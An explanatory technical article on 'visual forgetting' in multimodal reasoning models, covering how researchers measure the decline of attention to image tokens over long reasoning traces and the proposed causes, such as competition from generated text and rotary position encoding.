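# Declining visual grounding during long chains of multimodal reasoning

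## What is visual grounding, and what is said to decline?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Visual grounding is the degree to which the text it produces depends on the image and agrees with it. (Computer-vision researchers also use the phrase for a separate task, finding a named object in an image and drawing a box around it.) Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Several research groups have reported that grounding weakens as the reasoning gets longer, so that late in the text the model relies mostly on its own earlier sentences and hardly on the image. Researchers usually call this visual forgetting. It is not necessarily a fault, since a model that has already written down the relevant facts from an image may no longer need it.

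### A geometry problem, from pixels to answer

A geometry problem might read, "In the figure, D lies on side BC of triangle ABC. Find angle BAD." The diagram labels angle ABD as 40° and angle ADB as 100°, but the text includes neither value. The angles of triangle ABD add up to 180°, so angle BAD is 40°, which nobody can work out from the text alone.

Most open models handle such a problem with three parts, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen team at Alibaba, 2025) describes as a vision encoder, a small connecting network called the merger, and a large language model. The encoder turns each small patch of the diagram into a vector, a list of numbers. The merger compresses every 2×2 block of vectors into one vector of the size the language model takes as input. These compressed vectors are the image tokens (many papers say "visual tokens"), and a single image can produce many of them.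 *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that LLaVA, an open model family used in much of the early work, turns a 336×336-pixel picture into 576 tokens.

The image tokens then join the text in a single sequence. In LLaVA, the system prompt (the standing instructions) comes first, followed by the image tokens, the user's question, and the model's response. The model writes its response one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it through a mechanism called attention.

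A language model is a stack of layers (32 in the smaller LLaVA-1.5), and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Within a head, every token has a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, and the token at the current position $t$ also has a query vector $q_t$. The head compares that query with the key of each token so far and converts the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

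Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. The image's attention share is the sum of the weights on image tokens, $\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_{t,j}$. Researchers usually average it over heads, and often over layers too. They can do this only for open-weight models, because companies with closed models do not expose the attention weights.

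No token attends to later ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the model has computed them. The software therefore keeps them in memory, in the KV cache. The model computes the diagram's keys and values once, before writing the first word, and they remain available up to the last. Any forgetting would therefore consist of later tokens drawing less on keys and values that are still in memory.

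Suppose the model writes, "The diagram marks angle B as 40° and angle ADB as 100°, so angle BAD is 180° − 40° − 100° = 40°." The model must get the two marked angles from the image tokens, directly or indirectly, but it can do the subtraction using only the words it has just written.

In textbook problems, a line from a corner to the opposite side is very often an altitude. A model that relies on this pattern may wrongly write "AD is perpendicular to BC" and answer 50°. That statement is a visual hallucination, meaning a claim about the image that the image contradicts or does not support. It comes from a language prior, which is what the model expects from text alone, whatever the image shows.

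### How models learn to reason at length

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the working that a model writes before its final answer. *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multimodal chain of thought, describes the idea as breaking a complex problem into explicit intermediate steps. Here, a reasoning model is a vision-language model that developers have trained to write long traces, and its base model is the model they started with. Developers have two main ways to turn a base model into a reasoning model.

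The more direct way is supervised fine-tuning, in which the base model learns to reproduce traces written by a stronger model. In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2-VL as the base model and QVQ-72B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, as the teacher. The teacher's first attempts were wrong on 55.8% of the problems. For each of these, the team sampled eight more attempts and kept the shortest correct one. They also kept only traces of 200 to 8,000 tokens, after finding that the longest ones often contained logical errors and shortcuts. Even with that limit, a trace can be more than ten times as long as a 576-token image.

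The alternative is reinforcement learning, most often with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a reward model or a simple check of the result scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO doesn't need the second network that older methods train to estimate how good an answer should be. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training as making the model more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others.

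When the score covers only the final result, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. In the geometry problem, the token that copies "100°" from the diagram gets as much credit as the tokens that do the subtraction. A guess that AD is an altitude would also get full credit in another problem where it happens to be true. The plain version of the method therefore encourages the model to consult the picture only indirectly, by scoring wrong answers lower.

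Developers use fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. Zhu and colleagues' table of models lists Virgo as using only fine-tuning, Visual-RFT only reinforcement learning, and Vision-R1 both. The Qwen team trained the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL by fine-tuning them on long traces, then distilling from a stronger teacher, then applying reinforcement learning with a method called SAPO instead of GRPO. The distillation used only text, but the team found that it also improved multimodal reasoning. To guard against language priors, they removed visual mathematics problems from the fine-tuning data if another of their models could solve them without the picture.

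### Why the image enters only once

Sun and colleagues point out that a text-based system keeps restating phrases such as "triangle ABC" or "equation (1)", and that this repetition ties each step to the original problem. Each restatement also adds new tokens, with their own keys and values, close to where the model is currently writing. By the end of a long trace, "angle ADB = 100°" may appear five or six times.

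These models cannot renew the diagram in this way because they write only text. They can restate a description of the picture, but not the picture itself. To use a detail they have not yet described, they must attend back to the image tokens. In LLaVA's layout, those tokens also come before the question. Since tokens attend only backwards, the image tokens' keys and values cannot reflect the question or any later reasoning. Sun and colleagues conclude that the connection between visual details and the reasoning weakens over time because there is no built-in way to keep the visual information active. This plausibly explains why text should have an advantage, but it does not by itself establish how large the advantage is or whether the model needs the picture again.

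Some newer designs depart from this arrangement. Qwen3-VL has a component called DeepStack, which adds features from three levels of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model. This gives the image tokens more detail, but they stay at the start. "Thinking with images" is a larger departure. The Qwen team trained the model to call tools partway through its reasoning and use what they return. When the model calls an image-cropping tool, new image tokens enter late in the trace.

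### Earlier findings, and the name

The suspicion that models rely on text at the expense of the image is older than reasoning models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) compared captioning systems and found that those that invented more objects tended to make the same mistakes as a pure language model. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that invented objects cluster towards the end of a description, and suggested that earlier errors and uncertainties accumulate and mislead the model.

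The closest forerunner of visual forgetting is an effect that Favero, Zancato and colleagues at Amazon called "conditioning dilution" or "fading memory". In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), they had LLaVA caption photographs and, at each position, computed the model's next-token probabilities with and without the image. The distance between the two distributions measures how much the image affects the prediction at that point. (They mostly used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.) On average, the distance shrank as the caption went on, meaning that the predictions drifted towards the language prior. Invented objects were very rare near the beginning and became more frequent as the distance fell.

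Favero and colleagues also recognize that a small distance does not always signal danger. Once a model has written "Peanut bu", it will complete the phrase the same way with or without the image. More generally, they concede that dilution is not necessarily a problem if the text already contains everything relevant from the image. The later dispute about reasoning models is largely about how often this is true.

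Another objection is that errors could pile up late in a caption even if the influence of the image stayed constant. *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) showed that models tend to leave details for the later part of a caption, and details are presumably easier to get wrong. The same paper gives an example of text misleading the model. LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a scene, but four when the researchers hid the caption's earlier words, which included "several". *IKOD* (2025) examined eight models on 500 captions and found that invented objects came later than real ones in all eight, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of position. Invented objects also coincided with less attention to the image, though the gap ranged from 9.7% down to only 0.1%.

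The FastV paper by Chen and colleagues is often cited in this literature, but it reports a drop in attention to the image from early to late layers of the network, not from the start to the end of an answer. Using 1,000 image–text pairs, they found that in LLaVA-1.5, after the second layer, an image token receives on average only about 0.2% of the attention that a system-prompt token receives. Peng, Lv and Hu (2026), in *ReGround*, cite this as evidence that attention to the image decays after the first few steps of writing. The figures can't show this because they add up attention over all the tokens of an answer. A model could show the drop across layers at every token and still attend to the image as much at the end of its answer as at the beginning.

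Sun and colleagues applied the idea to long reasoning and named it "visual forgetting". They were building a multimodal counterpart to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, when they noticed that models lost track of the image in tasks such as geometry. They define visual forgetting as a growing tendency, as the context lengthens, to base the next step on the text already written instead of the image, which leads the model to continue faulty reasoning and perform worse. As evidence, they showed that attention to the image falls over a reasoning trace, and that deleting the image halfway through reduces accuracy only slightly. Peng and colleagues call much the same thing "visual grounding decay".

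### Three claims under one name

The definition conflates three claims that need different evidence: that attention to the image falls, that reliance on the image falls, and that hallucination rises.

Attention to the image falls when the model's attention weights on the image tokens fall, but this alone shows little about whether the model still uses visual information. Chen and colleagues discarded half of the image tokens after the second layer of a LLaVA model without lowering its average score over a range of tasks. They suggest that the early layers gather the relevant visual information into a few other tokens, which the later layers then attend to. If so, an attention head may use information from the image while placing almost no weight on the image tokens themselves.

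Reliance is how much the model's output would change if the image were absent or different. Favero and colleagues' distance measures this for one token at a time. In the image-removal test, researchers delete the image tokens partway through a trace to measure reliance for everything that follows. Low reliance can be harmless or harmful. In the geometry problem, once both angles are in the text, the subtraction gives the same result with or without the diagram. But if the model has written down only the 40° at B and relies just as little on the diagram, it has to guess the angle at D, probably by assuming the line is an altitude.

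Testing whether hallucination rises requires checking the model's statements against the picture, which is also possible for closed models. Raw counts can mislead, because a trace of 3,000 tokens has room for more false statements than a caption even if the error rate is no higher. Published results are mixed. On HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and reasoning about images where higher is better, the largest Qwen3-VL model scores 66.7 in its thinking version and 63.2 in its ordinary version. On OCRBench, which tests the reading of text in images, the thinking version does worse, at 875 against 920. The two versions differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so neither gap can be attributed to length alone.

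## How is attention to the image measured, and how far does it fall?

Nearly all the published curves show attention to the image falling as the model writes. The size of the drop depends on how the researchers add up the attention weights, which layers they include and how they average traces of different lengths, so a reported fall to "20% of its initial level" means little without those details.

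### Adding up the weights

For every token it writes, a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer produces $L \times H$ attention shares for the image, one per head. If $s_t^{(l,h)}$ is the share in head $h$ of layer $l$, the usual summary is the average over all layers and heads:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} s_t^{(l,h)}$$

*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) plots this average, and *IKOD* uses the same formula for captions. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) averages only over the heads within each layer, which gives a separate value for each layer.

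Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, use the mean weight per image token. They add up the weights on all image tokens in all layers and divide by the number of those weights that are above zero:

$$W_t = \frac{\sum_{l} \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_{t,j}^{(l)}}{\sum_{l} \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \mathbf{1}[a_{t,j}^{(l)} > 0]}$$

Here $a_{t,j}^{(l)}$ is the weight in layer $l$, averaged over its heads. Attention weights are always positive, so the divisor is the number of layers times $N$, the number of image tokens, and $W_t = S_t / N$, unless rounding has turned some tiny weights into exact zeros. For a single picture $N$ never changes, so the two curves have the same shape, and when one falls to a quarter of its initial level, so does the other. The two measures can differ across pictures or models. A high-resolution diagram may yield several times as many image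 tokens as a thumbnail, and its mean weight will then be several times lower for the same share.

An average over all heads can also hide a few heads that keep attending to the image, so Sammani and Deligiannis also take the largest value across all layers and heads, $M_t = \max_{l,h} s_t^{(l,h)}$. They call it an upper bound on the image's influence, but it only bounds the attention share, since a head can get visual information from other tokens too.

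Suppose a model has one layer and two heads, and the triangle diagram from the geometry problem becomes four image tokens. The invented numbers below compare an early token of the trace with a late token, at which the model copies the label "100°" from the diagram. The last row repeats the early token, but with the diagram as eight image tokens.

| | Head A, weights on the image | Head B, weights on the image | Average share | Mean weight per image token | Maximum share |
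|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early token | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| Late token | 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.005, 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.21 | 0.0525 | 0.40 |
| Early token, eight image tokens | 0.05 on each | 0.025 on each | 0.30 | 0.0375 | 0.40 |

The average share and the mean weight both fall by 30% between the early and the late token, while the maximum stays the same. Dividing the diagram into smaller pieces halves the mean weight but doesn't change the other two measures.

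By the late token, Head A has also concentrated almost all of its image attention on the one image token that matters, a change that none of these measures captures. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) pairs each head's share with an entropy score, which is low when the head's image attention is concentrated on a few image tokens and high when it is spread over many. Across five models and 1,500 samples from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the heads the paper identifies as visual combined a high share with low entropy. So the share could in principle fall while attention narrows onto the relevant detail, and a curve of $S_t$ alone doesn't show whether this or a loss of visual grounding has occurred.

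### How early and how far attention falls

Sammani and Deligiannis ran eight models on four benchmarks that cover visual mathematics, logic puzzles, general image questions and visual illusions. The models were four sizes of Qwen3-VL (2 to 32 billion parameters), three of InternVL-3.5 (4 to 38 billion) and Molmo2-8B. On every benchmark, the average share of attention on the image peaked within roughly the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own text rose sharply and kept rising. The maximum also declined for every model and benchmark, which rules out the possibility that a few heads attend to the image as strongly as ever while the rest lower the average. Larger models tended to have higher maxima than smaller ones.

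Jian and colleagues found that on MMMU, a benchmark of questions from many academic disciplines, attention to the image fell to 20–30% of its initial level after roughly 300 tokens. On three other benchmarks, they tracked only the last layer for 500 tokens. Attention to the image there fell below 10% in both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OpenVLThinker-7B, a reasoning model trained from it.

The percentage by which attention to the image falls depends on the starting point. Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention rises before it falls, so the drop can be measured from the first token or from the peak. If the image's share of attention is 0.20 at the first token, peaks at 0.30 and later settles at 0.10, it has fallen by 50% from the first token and by about 67% from the peak.

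Sun and colleagues measured the image's share of attention in each layer of a much larger reasoning model, QVQ-72B-Preview, at several points along the trace. The model still attended strongly to the image one-eighth of the way through. After that, attention fluctuated in individual layers but gradually declined overall. They also mapped attention token by token in layer 16, where the weights on the image tokens were visibly low after about 20% of the trace. That would be token 400 in a 2,000-token trace, which is roughly in line with Jian and colleagues' figure.

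The maps are weaker evidence than the layer curves. They come from what the paper describes as "several cases", and the brightness of each cell shows only that cell's weight, so the image region could look almost blank while receiving nearly a third of the attention. For example, if an image has 1,000 tokens and a total share of 0.30, its cells average 0.0003 each, and a single word with a weight of 0.05 is more than 150 times brighter.

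Drops this large also occur without long reasoning. *IKOD* reports that attention to the image falls by 53% to 80% between the first and last twentieth of ordinary captions for seven of its eight models.

Sinha and colleagues found a pattern that doesn't fit a steady decline. They had models put their reasoning and their answer in separately marked spans, and recorded attention to the image throughout. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B it was intermittent during the reasoning and then peaked sharply as the model wrote its answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B divided its attention more evenly. To compare six models, they computed an answer–think ratio, the total attention to the image over the answer divided by the total over the reasoning:

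$$\text{ATR} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \sum_{l} s_t^{(l)}}{\sum_{t \in \text{think}} \sum_{l} s_t^{(l)}}$$

where $s_t^{(l)}$ is the average share over the heads of layer $l$. The ratio ranged from 0.231, for InternVL3.5-8B on a test of fine-grained vision, to 0.875, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about charts. These are ratios of sums, and an answer is usually far shorter than the reasoning before it. With 80 tokens of reasoning and 4 of answer, a ratio of 0.875 would mean that the average answer token attended to the image 17.5 times as much as the average reasoning token. The same property makes the ratio awkward for comparing models, because it drops whenever a model writes a longer trace, even if attention per token stays the same. Still, the late peak in the smaller model shows that low attention in the middle of a trace needn't be permanent.

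Some evidence doesn't depend on attention weights. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut each trace into ten segments of equal token length and had GPT-4.1 label the reflection in each one. Visual reflection means reconsidering the picture, as in "Let me double-check the image", and verbal reflection means reconsidering the argument. Verbal reflection peaked around the middle of the trace and then fell, while visual reflection declined from start to finish. This method misses any checking that the model doesn't write out, and it relies on GPT-4.1's labels, but it requires no choice of heads or layers and would work on closed models that show their reasoning. Jin and colleagues also visualized attention in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and report that it moved from the image tokens to the reasoning tokens as the trace grew.

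Most of these curves cover a few hundred tokens. Sammani and Deligiannis describe their four benchmarks as long-form, but their prompts ask the model to describe its thought process "briefly", and Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 109 tokens on one of them. By comparison, the nine small reasoning models that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* averaged between 262 and 473 tokens on reasoning questions. The decline is therefore well documented over the first few hundred tokens, but the evidence for traces of several thousand tokens comes from fewer models and relies more on visualizations.

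### Reasoning models against their base models

Jian and colleagues found that on MMMU, the reasoning model OpenVLThinker-7B attended to the image less than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which they say reinforces reliance on earlier text. However, they describe OpenVLThinker as having gone through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning with GRPO, as do Liu and colleagues, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two stages. The models also write different text. At token 200, the reasoning model may be in the middle of a calculation while the base model is still describing the image, and their attention would then differ even if training hadn't changed how they use the image.

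Liu and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how a reasoning model and a non-reasoning counterpart divided attention among the image, the user's instruction and the system prompt. The reasoning model gave the image little attention throughout, and even less in its deeper layers, while the instruction received more. In the non-reasoning model, attention to the image stayed fairly high and stable from the shallow to the intermediate layers. A heatmap drawn over the image showed a similar difference, with the non-reasoning model's attention concentrated on the relevant regions and the reasoning model's sparse and scattered.

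This is a difference between models, not a decline along a trace. A reasoning model that follows its instructions more closely might show the same shift towards the instruction at its first token. The three categories also leave out the model's own generated text, where Sammani and Deligiannis found that attention goes.

To isolate the effect of length, Liu and colleagues made one model reason for longer. They averaged its hidden states (the vectors that pass from one layer to the next) over a set of long traces, did the same for short traces, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the hidden states in every layer makes the model write more. In the heatmaps, lengthened reasoning came with less attention to the image and more to the instruction. In their worked example, the model was asked whether a picture contained a grey wall. It found the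 wall when it reasoned normally. With lengthened reasoning, its attention to the image tokens dropped further and concentrated towards the end of the instruction.

Steering can shift attention directly, regardless of the length of the trace, because it changes the hidden states from which each layer computes its queries and keys. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. The same paper also lengthens reasoning without steering, by appending the word "Wait" when the model stops. Measuring attention in those runs would be a cleaner test.

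All the models that Liu and colleagues studied come from Qwen2.5-VL, as does OpenVLThinker. The evidence that reasoning training itself lowers attention to the image consists of one model pair in the first study, and heatmaps and a single worked question in the second. It is much weaker than the evidence that attention falls over the course of a reasoning trace.

### Last layer or middle layers?

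Jian and colleagues treat the last layer as the one where attention to the image is "most significant" and use it to compute a reward in training. In Sammani and Deligiannis's maps of Qwen3-VL, however, the intermediate layers attend most to the image. The early and late layers attend much less, and attention in the last layers stays weak throughout the response.

Dividing by the number of image tokens can't be the reason. Every layer of a given model processes the same image tokens, so the division doesn't change how the layers rank.

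The way a study combines attention heads could affect which layers appear to attend most to the image. Jian and colleagues average over the heads in each layer, while Sammani and Deligiannis's layer maps show only the strongest head. If a middle layer has one head at 0.80 and seven at 0.02, and the last layer has all eight at 0.20, the middle layer scores higher by the maximum (0.80 to 0.20) but lower by the average (0.12 to 0.20). *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* reports that heads within a layer do differ in this way and criticizes layer averages for that reason.

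The models also differ. Jian and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its descendants. Qwen3-VL adds DeepStack, which supplies extra visual features to the early layers and might change where later layers attend. But Liu and colleagues also studied descendants of Qwen2.5-VL, and their reasoning model attended less to the image in deeper layers. If the last layer attended most to the image across the Qwen2.5-VL family, they should have seen attention rise in the final layers.

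The remaining possibility is that the last-layer claim is weak. Jian and colleagues support it with one remark about their layer-wise curves. Elsewhere they say their model's advantage over OpenVLThinker is in the "middle and deep" layers, but the plot they cite shows only the last layer. "Most significant" could also mean that the decline is clearest in that layer, rather than that attention to the image is highest there.

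The middle layers seem more likely to be where the model takes in most of the image, and Sammani and Deligiannis report that deleting the image tokens from the last five layers reduced accuracy only slightly on most benchmarks. *IKOD* complicates this slightly by reporting strong early attention in both middle and deep heads. Neither side plots the average and the maximum by layer for the same model on the same traces, which would show whether the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Until someone does, the fall below 10% in the last layer is best read as a finding about that layer only, since the model may never have taken in most of the image there.

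### Averaging traces of different lengths

A curve that averages over many questions has another weakness. Some traces end after 100 tokens and others run past 1,000, so the average at token 600 includes only the traces that reach that point, and these may differ from the shorter ones in ways other than length.

The average share of attention on the image can fall over the course of reasoning even if it stays constant in every trace, because shorter traces drop out of the average. Suppose 50 of 100 traces stop at token 200 and have a constant image share of 0.30, while the other 50 run to token 800 with a constant share of 0.10. The average is 0.20 for the first 200 tokens and 0.10 afterwards, so a plot would show attention to the image halving. If the two shares were swapped, the average would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, and an effect like that could hide a moderate real decline.

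*Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports that, on 100 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct traces averaged 418 tokens and its incorrect ones 547. Incorrect traces are therefore overrepresented at late token positions. If the model attends less to the image from the start on questions it gets wrong, average attention will fall at later positions even if it stays constant within each trace. If the model instead attends more to the image on difficult questions, the same imbalance would push the late average up.

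Sammani and Deligiannis partly address this problem. They pad the shorter responses so that positions line up, exclude the padding from the averages, and stop each curve once fewer than 20% of the samples remain. The cutoff keeps a few very long responses from determining the end of the curve, but the mix of questions can still change as samples drop out, and up to four-fifths of them may be gone by the end.

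The alternative is to measure position as a fraction of the trace. *IKOD* uses twentieths, and Sun and colleagues use eighths. Every trace then contributes to every point, so the mix of questions stays constant. However, each point combines very different amounts of text. The first twentieth of a 100-token response is 5 tokens, all of them before or around the early peak, while the first twentieth of a 2,000-token trace is 100 tokens and includes much of the decline. Using fractions also puts all the final answers at the right-hand end of the curve, where a late peak like the one in Qwen2.5-VL-3B would show up clearly. Counting in tokens scatters those answers along the curve and blurs the peak.

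Both kinds of curve fall, including the kind in which every trace contributes to every point. A changing mix of questions can't cause a fall there, so the decline is very unlikely to be an artefact of averaging. The exact percentages are less certain, especially towards the end of a curve. Plotting traces of similar length together, with a separate curve for each group, would guard against this problem and show whether attention falls after a certain number of tokens or at a certain stage of the solution.

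## Why does attention to the image fall as the text grows?

Attention to the image falls partly because a head's attention weights sum to one, so every new token takes some of the total. But the number of tokens alone would cause a much smaller fall than researchers have measured. They have also attributed the fall to the growing distance between the image and the current token, to tokens that collect attention without carrying content, and to the way developers train reasoning models.

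### Competition from new text

Suppose an image has 1,000 tokens, the prompt has 100, and a head gives every token equal weight. Once the model has written $t$ tokens, the image's attention share is

$$\frac{1000}{1000 + 100 + t}$$

If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the image's share in this example would be 91% at the start, 71% after 300 tokens and 32% after 2,000. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the example only illustrates the effect of token count alone.

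After 300 tokens, the image in the example still has 79% of its initial share, whereas Jian and colleagues measured 20–30% on MMMU at about that point. To bring the example down to 25%, each generated token has to draw more than an equal weight. If it draws $w$ times the weight of a prompt token, and image and prompt tokens stay equal to one another, then

$$\frac{1000}{1100 + 300w} = 0.25 \times \frac{1000}{1100}$$

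and $w = 11$. The factor depends on the size of the image, and with 576 image tokens it would be about 7. Because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, an elevenfold weight needs a gap of only $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$ between scores.

If the image and the prompt lose the same fraction of their attention, the image falls to a quarter of its initial share when the generated text holds three-quarters of all attention, whether the image started with 91% or 20%.

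Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, turn the competition argument into a theorem. Let $\beta$ be the most that all the image tokens together could contribute to the denominator of the attention formula, and let $\mu$ be the least that a text token contributes on average. The image's share then satisfies

$$S_t \le \frac{\beta}{\beta + \mu t}$$

and this upper limit eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The theorem assumes that the average text token never contributes less than $\mu$, however long the text becomes. It also computes $\beta$ as if every image token had the highest possible score at once, which can make the limit very loose. If $\beta$ is 10,000 times $\mu$, for example, the image could still have 83% of the attention after 2,000 tokens.

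In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to describe photographs in extreme detail, as if for a painter who couldn't see them. They chose this task because each sentence should require the image, but the image's share of attention still fell roughly as $1/t$. So the decline can't come entirely from models moving on to arithmetic that doesn't need the image, although a model may also run out of new details to look at during a very long description.

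Early on, a $1/t$ decline is much steeper than equal weights would produce. Between tokens 100 and 200, the image's share in the equal-we"example falls by only 8%, while a $1/t$ decline would halve it. Generated tokens must therefore have received far more than equal weight in this experiment too. Huang and colleagues also tracked the ratio of the text's contribution to the image's. It rose linearly at first, then levelled off at nearly 100. They attribute the plateau to a limit on how much earlier text the model effectively attends to. If so, adding more text eventually stops reducing the image's share.

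The number of tokens also fails to predict which models lose the most. In *IKOD*'s captioning experiments on eight models, the image's share of attention fell least in InstructBLIP (26%), which represents a picture with only 32 tokens, and most in LLaVA-OneVision (80%), which can use up to 8,748 (Pathak and Han, 2026, *ASAP*). If every token received equal attention, images with fewer tokens would lose more of their share. With a 20-token prompt and a 100-token caption, a 32-token image would lose 66% of its initial share and a 576-token image only 14%. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that images with more tokens lose more, but something other than the token count must be producing most of the variation.

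Competition from the text doesn't force attention to the image down at every step, because a model can raise its scores for the image tokens, as the late peak that Sinha and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL-3B suggests. A full explanation therefore needs to include why the scores usually favour the recent text. One reason is that the next word depends heavily on the words just before it, and another may be the distance from the image.

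### Distance and rotary position encoding

The attention formula has no notion of word order, so models have to add it. Most current ones use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian, in the default settings. When a head compares a query with a key, only the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens affects the result. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is

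$$a(\Delta) = \sum_{j=1}^{d/2} |q_j|\,|k_j| \cos(\Delta\,\theta_j + \varphi_j)$$

where $q_j$ and $k_j$ are the $j$-th arrows of the query and key, $\theta_j$ is their speed of rotation, and $\varphi_j$ is the angle between them before any rotation.

If all the arrows have the same length and each query arrow starts out pointing the same way as its key arrow, the score is highest at distance zero. As the distance grows, the pairs turn by different amounts and their contributions to the score partly cancel. With 64 pairs and the default speeds, the score at distance 300 is about 31% of its maximum. Since the image comes before the response, each word the model writes puts the image one position further away. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) linked this "long-term decay" to vision-language models inventing objects, and several later papers give it as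 the reason attention to the image falls.

The mathematical support for this claim is an upper bound:

$$|a(\Delta)| \le C \sum_{j=1}^{d/2} \left| \sum_{l=1}^{j} e^{i\theta_l \Delta} \right|$$

The sum on the right tends to shrink as the distance grows, but attention doesn't have to shrink with it. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it must, yet a score can rise from 1 to 2 while its upper bound drops from 10 to 5. The factor $C$ also depends on the query and key, as the derivation in *CoMemo* (2025) shows, so it can be larger for a later word than for an earlier one. Finally, the bound limits the absolute value of the score, so a tighter bound can force a negative score up towards zero. If a score rises from −5 to −1, the token's weight before normalization increases about 55 times.

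*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) shows that the decay in attention with distance depends on the queries and keys. It appeared when their entries were all equal, as in the usual argument for RoPE, but not when the entries were drawn at random. The paper also proves that for any query and any chosen distance, some key produces the strongest attention at exactly that distance.

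In Gemma 7B, a text-only model, they found that most heads rely mainly on the slowest pairs. Over 2,000 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only about 0.2 radians, reducing the contribution of two aligned arrows by 2%. Distance would therefore barely affect the scores of a head that uses these pairs to match tokens by meaning. *Beyond Real* (2025) likewise notes that queries and keys with similar meanings keep a high score on average at any distance. Neither result rules out decay with distance in vision-language models, whose heads may compare text with images differently.

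Pathak and Han found that, in the models they studied, the last image tokens, which cover the bottom of the picture, attract more attention than the first ones, whatever they show. A pruning method that keeps only the most-attended tokens therefore discarded the background of a parking lot and missed the third car. Pathak and Han attribute this to RoPE, because the last image tokens are closest to the question. However, these tokens can also attend to the rest of the image, while the first ones can't, so they may attract more attention because they contain more information. Pathak and Han's fix lets earlier image tokens attend to later ones and leaves RoPE unchanged, so its success doesn't show that RoPE is the cause.

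Cho, Baek and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference*. They cut LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens to 64, then either kept the remaining tokens' original positions or renumbered them consecutively, which brought them closer to the text. The image lost attention in both versions, but substantially more with the original positions. Competition can't explain the difference, because both versions have the same number of tokens. Renumbering also changes the distances between image tokens, which could contribute, but the experiment is good evidence that position matters within the few hundred tokens where attention to the image drops most steeply.

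### Keeping the distance constant

If distance causes the decline, a model should keep attending to the image when the image never gets further away. Chen, Ni and colleagues built models that keep this distance fixed. When a text token attends to other text, it uses its normal position, but when it attends to the image, it uses the position of the first token in its stretch of text. The 2,000th word is then as close to the image as the first. This removes the effect of distance, but text and image tokens still compete for attention because the attention weights still sum to one.

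They trained small models with and without this change, mostly using the language model Qwen2.5-3B, and then inserted unrelated text between the image and the question. With 8,000 inserted tokens, keeping the distance constant raised average accuracy on 19 benchmarks from 44.69% to 48.79% for the multimodal version of RoPE that Qwen introduced. Two other versions, including one that Qwen3-VL uses, improved by about 2 points each. Without the inserted text, the change made almost no difference.

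In the unmodified model, attention to the image fell steadily as the inserted text grew to 32,000 tokens. Keeping the distance constant slowed the fall but didn't stop it, and Chen, Ni and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to competition. The accuracy figures suggest a similar split. With the Qwen3-VL version of the encoding, 8,000 tokens of inserted text lowered accuracy by 5.0 points in the unmodified model (from 51.5% to 46.5%) and by 2.9 points in the modified one, so a constant distance prevented about two-fifths of the loss.

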